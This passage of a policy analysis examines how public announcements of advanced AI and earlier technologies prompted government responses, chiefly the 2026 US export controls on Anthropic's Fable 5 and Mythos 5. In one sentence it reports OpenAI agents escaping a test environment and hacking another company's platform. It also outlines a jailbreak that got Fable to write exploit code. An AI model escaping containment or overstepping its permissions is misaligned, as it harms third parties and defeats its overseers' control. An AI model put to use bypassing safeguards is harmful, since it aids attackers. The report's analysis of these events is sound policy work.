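Other pressures were growing at the same time and could have moved the White House towards some kind of order even without Mythos. GZERO Media points to polls in which only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and to anger about data centres and energy costs.

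If Anthropic had briefed the same officials and given the model to the same organisations but published nothing, Bessent would probably still have warned the banks, and the agencies he and others ran would still have wanted access. Canadian and British regulators might have reacted days or weeks later, but probably not much later than that, because more than 50 organisations would have known about the model and Fortune had already reported on it. Publicity's effect on the executive order is harder to judge. It probably brought the order forward more than it created the demand for one, because Bessent, who wanted it signed, was concerned about AI and cyberattacks before the launch.

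### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the government had taken much harsher action against Anthropic for a reason unrelated to any announcement. The Pentagon wanted the company's models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", and Trump declared that every federal agency must stop using its products. Anthropic sued, arguing that the Pentagon had violated the First and Fifth Amendments, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. By mid-April the wider ban was on hold, but an appeals court had declined for the time being to suspend the Pentagon's designation.

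The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a product it already knew. Anthropic could have published nothing about its models' abilities that year and still had the same dispute.

If anything, the Mythos announcement improved Anthropic's position. Departments that Trump had told to drop the company were soon negotiating for its newest model. Leah Siskind, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Nextgov/FCW that the government "needs to make amends with Anthropic".

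Capability still mattered in both episodes, but publicity seems to have mattered only in the second. The Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard over a mediocre model, and some officials who disliked Anthropic also considered its tools the best available for national security, according to Axios.

### Do warnings invite state control?

When a company says its product could help attackers disrupt banks and hospitals, it gives the state a reason to take charge of the product. If the claim is true, voters may reasonably ask why a private firm decides who can have it.

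Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, made a version of this argument to GZERO Media in April. No law had required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and Frazier expected the federal government to start requiring safety measures before release. He said that "especially after Mythos" people believed a core part of any legislation was checking whether laboratories follow their own safeguards. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, thought opposing all AI regulation would soon become "politically untenable".

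Opponents of the May draft also linked it to alarm about AI. One person familiar with the decision to pull the order told Axios it was "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, doubted that the American government would make companies delay their models, because laboratories and investors would react badly. The June order matched Hurel's expectation, since the preview it offers is voluntary.

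Another reply is that the capability would have forced governments to act whatever Anthropic said. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026). Good evidence supports this. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos, and in February it had classed another, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW that observers had been waiting for a model like Mythos for some time.

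The reply is more convincing about whether governments would have stepped in than about when or how. By Graham's estimate, rivals might have taken as long as 18 months to release something comparable. If every developer had kept quiet in the meantime, the first public sign of the new capability might have been a serious attack. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that a White House forced to improvise after such an attack would probably overreach, and they prefer rules that people can debate in advance. If they are right, a company that warns the public may prompt the government to intervene earlier but less harshly.

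### The November 2026 lawsuit

Four nonprofit groups sued on 12 November for much stricter control than the order provides. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

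The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the AI companies' own leaders. It quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Earlier in the complaint, the plaintiffs summarise the companies' warnings and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The leaders' remarks help the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the danger and carried on.

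Public Citizen had criticized the industry over a warning before. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter about a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI cyberattacks, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused them of fighting the safeguards that would help.

The lawsuit is direct evidence that people cite companies' warnings when they ask the state to step in. It is weaker evidence that capability announcements prompt such requests, because several of the quotations are general remarks about AI, some more than ten years old. The plaintiffs could have quoted those remarks even after a quieter launch in 2026. The complaint also opens with things AI systems did, starting with the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs could have sued over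 those incidents alone, although they would have had less proof that the companies expected worse.

Companies can't always stay silent, either. Anthropic had to disclose its risks before its share offering, and the complaint also cites those disclosures. In a version filed two days before the lawsuit, the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

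A developer that stopped warning about its products and described them as harmless would risk a lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight.

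## Export controls that followed publications, launches and demonstrations

In June, a letter from the US Commerce Department was enough to get Claude Fable 5 taken offline the same evening, whereas the nonprofits that sued in November may wait years for a ruling. The department relied on export law, which governments had already used on cryptography, virology and computer chips soon after someone made a striking advance public. Some of those controls were a response to the disclosure, while others were well under way before it.

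### How export law reaches a new technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most American export controls on dual-use technology. Its main tool is a list of items that need a licence, often with a numerical threshold such as a chip's computing speed. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of some AI models to the list. According to JD Supra, the entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the weights private.

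In May of that year, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally deleted the entry in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government therefore had no working list entry for AI models when Fable came out.

Information that anyone can get and freely pass on is generally exempt from US export controls. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists open libraries, public conferences and websites as ways to publish, but it excludes some encryption software and computer files that a machine can use to make a gun. Because publication usually ends the government's control, officials who want to restrict an idea have a reason to act before it is published. When an AI company publishes its model's test scores in a launch post but keeps the weights private, the exemption covers only the scores.

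Under the rules that BIS administers, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A laboratory could make one by discussing controlled technology at a staff meeting that foreign engineers attend.

The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a named company that a particular export now needs a licence. It can take effect at once, without public notice. Under the rule that Commerce later used against Anthropic, BIS reviews licence applications with "a presumption of denial". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

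How long a control takes to prepare helps in judging what caused it. Officials can write a letter in a day, so one that arrives three days after a launch may well be a response to it. A rule of more than 100 pages takes months to prepare, so if BIS publishes one seven weeks after a launch, its staff almost certainly started work before the launch.

| Public act | Official reaction | Interval | Reason given |
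|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford paper on cryptography, November 1976 | Warning letter from a National Security Agency employee, July 1977 | About 8 months | Arms-export rules cover encryption |
| Talk on an altered H5N1 flu virus, September 2011 | US board asks journals to omit details, December 2011; Dutch export licence, April 2012 | About 3 and 7 months | Somebody could misuse the methods |
| Biren presents its BR100 chip, 9 August 2022 | Letter to Nvidia, 26 August; new chip rules, 7 October | 17 and 59 days | Military use in China |
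| Huawei starts selling the Mate 60 Pro, 29 August 2023 | Revised chip rules, 17 October | 49 days | Gaps in the 2022 rules |
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, 9 April | 79 days | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | 3 days | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |

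### The 1977 warning to cryptographers

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. Until then, governments had dominated serious research on codes. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published their paper, scheduled a symposium for October 1977 at which researchers would present more such work.

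In July the IEEE received a letter warning that it and the researchers could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act over the presentations. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA, the American codebreaking service. Meyer complained that the IEEE had been publishing and exporting articles on encryption over the previous months, so publication almost certainly prompted the letter.

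It is less clear that the government had anything to do with the warning, which the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes as unofficial. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talks went ahead, although Hellman presented the work of two students, who had more to lose from a prosecution. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms rules to stop researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment.

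Publication drew a threat from one NSA employee. The agency itself used official powers against a professor at the University of Wisconsin, putting the professor's patent application under a secrecy order. The government receives patent applications before the public can read them, so officials could act without a public announcement to alert them.

### H5N1 and the Dutch export licence

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference in Malta that a team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result with a hybrid virus, and both groups had submitted papers to journals.

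That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board feared misuse but had no power to enforce its request. The National Institutes of Health, which had helped pay for the research, had asked the board for advice on the manuscripts. The Malta talk may have made the matter more urgent, but the agency would have seen the papers anyway. After the researchers revised them, the board changed its mind in March 2012, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's.

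The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the revised paper to *Science* in Washington would count as exporting controlled technology. European Union rules cover dangerous pathogens and the knowledge needed to produce them. They exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but Dutch officials didn't think either exemption applied. Fouchier objected, then applied for a licence in April and received it within days. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

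The planned publication certainly caused both interventions, because officials were deciding whether the methods should leave the laboratory. Neither dispute was about Fouchier's announcement that the virus could spread through the air. The Malta audience, and soon news readers, learned that such a virus was possible months before anyone outside a small circle could read how to make it.

### Biren's BR100 and the October 2022 rules

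Biren, a Shanghai start-up, presented its BR100 chip and said it could outperform Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI. Within three weeks, the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring licences to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China and Russia. Much broader rules in October restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Officials justified them mainly by citing China's use of computing for weapons and military planning, and did not mention Biren.

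The BR100 would have been an odd reason to restrict American chips, because a ban achieves less when Chinese customers can buy good chips from Biren instead. The October rules also appear to have been aimed at Nvidia's chips. They required a licence for any chip that computed above a certain speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which was exactly the A100's rate. Nothing public suggests that the rules would have been different, or come later, if Biren had not announced the BR100.

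The presentation did affect Biren itself. TSMC manufactured its chips, and the rules also applied to foreign factories that use American technology. Biren had published performance figures that seemed to put the BR100 above the thresholds. TSMC reportedly suspended production, and Biren reportedly lowered its advertised data rate. Advertising a chip's speed gives officials and suppliers the figures they need to apply a threshold, regardless of why officials set it.

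### Huawei's surprise phone

The Chinese company Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Analysts who took the phone apart found a processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with a more advanced process than US officials had hoped to allow. Raimondo told Congress that the launch had upset her. BIS tightened the 2022 rules seven weeks after the launch.

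BIS had planned the revision before Huawei launched its phone, so it did not begin as retaliation. The press had reported in June that Commerce was preparing one. The launch probably made the revision harder to oppose in Washington, but its content fits a different problem. Nvidia had designed a version of the A100 for China, the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and so fell below the threshold for control. BIS dropped the data-rate test and relied on computing performance instead, which brought the A800 under control. A companion rule on chipmaking equipment was more relevant to Huawei's phone, but it also revised controls from the previous year.

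A laptop that Huawei announced later, in April 2024, seems to have had more effect. It used an Intel AI processor, and Republican members of Congress publicly asked why Intel still had permission to supply Huawei. Less than a month later, the Commerce Department revoked some of the licences that let American companies sell to Huawei, including Intel's. The department didn't give the laptop as its reason, but officials had known about Intel's licence for years, and it became a public embarrassment only after the announcement.

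### DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's H20

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, performed close to OpenAI's best on many tests. A week after its release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors worried that developers would need fewer expensive chips. Politicians were concerned about the chips China could still buy, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 export-control thresholds.

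By the end of January, the leaders of the House committee on China had asked the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, citing DeepSeek. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had referred to the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments.

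R1 gave these legislators an argument for a control that others had already proposed. Officials had considered limits on the H20 under President Biden, according to press reports. The launch may have moved the idea up the agenda, but it evidently wasn't enough by itself, since the government waited 79 days to act even though it can send a letter in a day.

The restriction was also short-lived. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia it would grant licences, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some stronger chips to China. DeepSeek had not become less capable in that time. Trade negotiations and lobbying by Nvidia are more likely explanations for the reversal than anything a Chinese developer announced.

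Morrison Foerster describe American chip controls as growing "in fits and starts" since October 2022, but with a clear long-term direction. The latest control, in November 2026, restricts chips for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) attributed this to advances in cloud computing, which let companies use American chips remotely from countries where they can't buy them. It named no model or launch.

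### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a few trusted partners. Anthropic told officials several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and they didn't object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

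Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable and found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past the safeguards. It told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, the Treasury secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies phoned senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

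The two sides describe the next day differently. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

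Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

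### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick referred to a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he didn't include evidence. Officials gave more specific reasons in public and to reporters, though these aren't all consistent.

David Sacks, who was still advising President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. On this account, Anthropic could have kept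 Fable on sale if it had treated Amazon's report more seriously.

Kessler, the BIS chief, gave Congress a different account, saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had raised any concerns, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for evaluating the model.

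Officials also imposed the controls partly because they thought a group linked to China had got into Mythos, according to a source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the controls. *The Washington Post* later reported that about 50 organisations with access to Mythos were missing from a list of 111 that the company had shown the government. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

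Worry about who had Mythos would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable. A jailbreak for Fable hardly matters for Mythos 5, which was meant to do much of what Fable would refuse. If the jailbreak had been the only problem, Lutnick could have restricted Fable alone.

Some observers suspected revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this and said the administration valued the company's technical abilities. The quick settlement that followed partly supports his account, though months of hostility had probably made officials less patient with Amodei.

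### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

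Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tried could write the same demonstration, even the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained little from using this jailbreak on Fable.

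Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

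Anthropic had an enormous financial interest in this conclusion. But it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the conclusion, while the government published no tests of its own. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what the jailbreak allowed.

That doesn't fully answer the government's concern. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. If Fable's safeguards had one gap, somebody might find a wider one that gave access to the model's rarer skills. Anthropic says making a model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible, though nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a broad range of Fable's hacking abilities. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much risk to accept from possible future jailbreaks.

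### A control that may have been waiting

The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to the *Post* report that Herrera and Nolan describe. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that the order was ready and that Amazon's findings were the final trigger. It also notes that the *Post* relied on anonymous sources and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper. Amazon looks less responsible for the order if the government had already decided to act.

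The government didn't object to the launch, which seems to conflict with the *Post*'s account. Both could be true if one agency wanted controls while others were content to let Fable launch. Kessler confirmed that the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review, which would normally have revealed such a disagreement.

Anthropic's launch announcement probably made almost no difference. Officials already knew what Fable was and when it would arrive. If the company had put the model on sale without a blog post, Amazon, which sells Claude to its own cloud customers, would presumably have tested it that week and found the same gap. Jassy's call was already scheduled. The release gave Amazon a product to test, and Amazon's report seems to have determined when the order was issued.

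Anthropic's earlier publicity is harder to dismiss. In the post about Amodei's refusal, reprinted in *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), Sacks reminded readers that Anthropic "itself widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked for regulation. A presidential adviser was citing a company's public warnings to defend a control on its products, and nobody has documented this in the chip cases. Albergotti (2026) made a similar point in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* on the night of the order, and thought that Anthropic would have to take some responsibility if the government had overreacted.

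Sacks was answering critics a day after the decision, so the argument may have been an afterthought. The government also had its own evidence, because it had used Mythos to find flaws in classified systems. But Anthropic's warnings may have changed how officials read Amazon's report. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, that security researchers find ways around AI safeguards all the time, and that they usually tell the company and let it fix the problem. Amazon's report reached the Treasury secretary within days partly because Anthropic had spent two months telling people that the model behind the safeguards was dangerous.

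### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order also stretched its legal basis, a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, by applying it to British and Canadian users too. Lutnick added a second legal basis, a 2018 law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

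Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is doubtful whether a customer who types a question and reads the answer has received an export at all. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, but Fable's users never see its weights, design or code. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and under its guidance, potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

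The government could reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it with much effort. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some of a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

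The essay also raises the exemption for published material as a possible defence, since Anthropic had offered Fable to the public. That argument seems weaker, because subscribers could buy Fable's answers but nobody could obtain the model itself and pass it on. A developer that lets anyone download its weights would have a much better claim. Perversely, the government may therefore find it easier to restrict a guarded model than an openly released one.

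In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the decision. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that access to a model in the cloud isn't an export. Commerce dropped the controls a week later.

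### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

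Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its commitments or if circumstances change, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

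Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that had restricted Fable, so if this account is right, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards Fable launched with.

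Anthropic also promised computing power for government tests, staff for joint research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed scale, officials and Anthropic might have argued on 12 June about the jailbreak's severity instead of whether the company was being serious.

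Kessler told Congress that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch, although Altman wrote that the process wasn't "optimal". Officials had asked for those limits before the public launch, so the launch can't have prompted the request.

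## Rival programmes and threats set off by announcements

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the US government's request because the company is subject to American law. A foreign government alarmed by an American laboratory's announcements has no such legal authority over the laboratory, but it can fund its own programme or, in the extreme case, try to damage the laboratory's.

News of a breakthrough makes money spent on the same goal look less likely to be wasted, and it makes officials afraid of coming second. That gives people who already wanted to work on the subject a good moment to ask for funds. By the time somebody exposes a false claim, the programme it prompted may already have staff and a budget.

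### Perón's fusion announcement

On 24 March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, told reporters that his country had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy" using hydrogen instead of uranium. He kept the foreign press out of the room, according to TIME's *Perón's Atom* (1951). He claimed that Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist working in a secret laboratory on a lake island, had mastered fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the Sun. Perón promised energy in half-litre bottles, like milk. Scientists abroad soon dismissed the claim, and Argentina eventually jailed Richter for misleading the president, according to *Proyecto Huemul*, a history by the international fusion project ITER.

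Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, heard about Richter's claim from his father. He didn't need to believe it to find the question interesting. Fusion needs a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms break up into charged particles, and no solid container can hold one. On a skiing holiday in Aspen just afterwards, Spitzer thought about holding the plasma with magnetic fields and came up with a tube twisted into a figure of eight, later named the stellarator. The U.S. Department of Energy credits this episode with starting the American fusion programme.

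Spitzer was unusually well prepared. He had studied hot gas between the stars for years and had recently heard the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén lecture on plasmas. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he and the physicist John Wheeler had considered setting up a group at Princeton to study thermonuclear explosions (Hammett 2024, *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*). The government gave Spitzer $50,000 for the first year, about $600,000 in 2024 money. Wheeler's half of the project worked on the hydrogen bomb and closed soon after the first thermonuclear explosion in late 1952, while Spitzer's half is now the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Princeton and Fusion Energy*).

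The Soviet Union had started fusion research before Perón's announcement. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) draws on Soviet archives and participants' recollections. Comparing its dates with the American ones shows how much came before the announcement.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | United States | Edward Teller holds seminars on controlled fusion |
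| July–August 1950 | Soviet Union | A soldier, Oleg Lavrentiev, sends Moscow a fusion proposal; Andrei Sakharov reviews it |
| October 1950 | Soviet Union | Sakharov and Igor Tamm finish first estimates for a magnetic reactor |
| January–February 1951 | Soviet Union | Weapons designers back the idea; a draft decree reaches Lavrenty Beria, who oversees the bomb |
| **24 March 1951** | **Argentina** | **Perón makes his announcement** |
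| 5 April 1951 | Soviet Union | Stalin approves work on a laboratory model |
| 5 May 1951 | Soviet Union | Stalin approves a full research programme |
| 11 May 1951 | United States | Spitzer presents his design to the Atomic Energy Commission |
| July 1951 | United States | Spitzer's funding begins |

In mid-April a Soviet minister, Dmitry Efremov, burst into the office of Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, with a magazine report of Richter's success. Kurchatov contacted Beria, who called an urgent meeting, and Stalin signed the larger decree within weeks. Shafranov writes in one place that no final decision had been made before April, but elsewhere lists Stalin's approval on 5 April, about ten days before Efremov's visit. Either way, Beria already had the draft when Efremov arrived, so the announcement can't have hurried Moscow by much more than a few weeks or months.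 ITER's suggestion that neither superpower had begun to contemplate controlled fusion is wrong.

The two countries worried more about each other than about Argentina. Shafranov writes that each was driven mainly by a determination not to fall behind the other in powerful weapons. Sakharov calculated that a reactor could make up to 100 grams of tritium a day for hydrogen bombs, and that it could make even more uranium-233, another bomb material.

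The announcement probably made more difference in the United States, where no proposal like Spitzer's was already awaiting approval. Even there, it may have brought fusion research forward by only a year or two. British physicists had patented a fusion reactor in 1946 and were running experiments by 1949, so the idea was available to anyone with the right training.

Later announcements affected the design of rivals' machines. In January 1958 British scientists mistakenly said they had heated plasma to more than three million degrees in a device called ZETA. Shafranov and a colleague in Moscow had to work out from newspaper stories what kind of machine ZETA was, and guessed wrong. But their analysis helped the case for T-3, a Soviet tokamak (a ring-shaped device that drives an electric current through the plasma).

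That September in Geneva, the Americans publicly presented Spitzer's stellarator. Kurchatov was so impressed that he pressed the T-3 team to switch to it. Shafranov and his colleague argued for the tokamak, and it survived. If Kurchatov had insisted, the American disclosure would have pushed a rival towards what was then the less successful design. The Soviet delegation also displayed its own stellarator in Geneva. According to an interview that Hammett quotes, a Soviet physicist later admitted that it was a fake, added so that the Americans couldn't boast of something the Soviets hadn't thought of.

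In 1968 Soviet scientists reported that their T-3 tokamak had reached about ten million degrees. Many foreigners doubted it, so the head of the Soviet programme invited British physicists to bring their own instruments. They brought five tons of equipment and confirmed the result. In 1970 Princeton rebuilt its largest stellarator as a tokamak in four months. Perón's false claim had set one American thinking, but a whole laboratory changed its equipment only after outsiders had checked the Soviet result.

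### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's trade ministry presented its Fifth Generation project to foreign experts at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The plan was for Japanese companies and a new institute to spend ten years building computers that could reason and converse, using many processors at once to run programs written as statements in logic. The ministry announced this goal and a target date without a machine to demonstrate.

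In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck told Americans that Japan might take over the most important industry of the future. Feigenbaum believed in this kind of AI and had co-founded companies that sold it, so a large American response would have suited both his convictions and his financial interests.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a big push in machine intelligence because he thought the technology was ready. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, found the Japanese project useful for selling the plan to Congress. A rising defence budget under President Reagan also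 helped.

American computer companies formed a research consortium, MCC, in 1982 and put Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, in charge. MCC's founder, William Norris of Control Data, had argued for shared research for years. Japanese firms had also taken a large part of the memory-chip market by then, which was a stronger reason to worry than Japan's ten-year plan.

Cause and effect are clearer in Britain's case. British officials and scientists attended the Tokyo conference, and within months the government asked John Alvey of British Telecom to lead a committee on how to respond. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government. British researchers already had public money for some related work, but AI had been short of funds since a damning official review in 1973. Without the Japanese announcement, a programme of that size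 would probably have come later or not at all.

The Japanese project closed in the 1990s without producing the commercial machines its planners had hoped for. Its rivals had spent large sums to match an achievement that never came, though some of the money paid for useful research. The case closely resembles that of AI timeline claims, because governments had to decide what to spend long before anyone could know whether the forecast was right.

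### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Huge numbers of Chinese people watched the match. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

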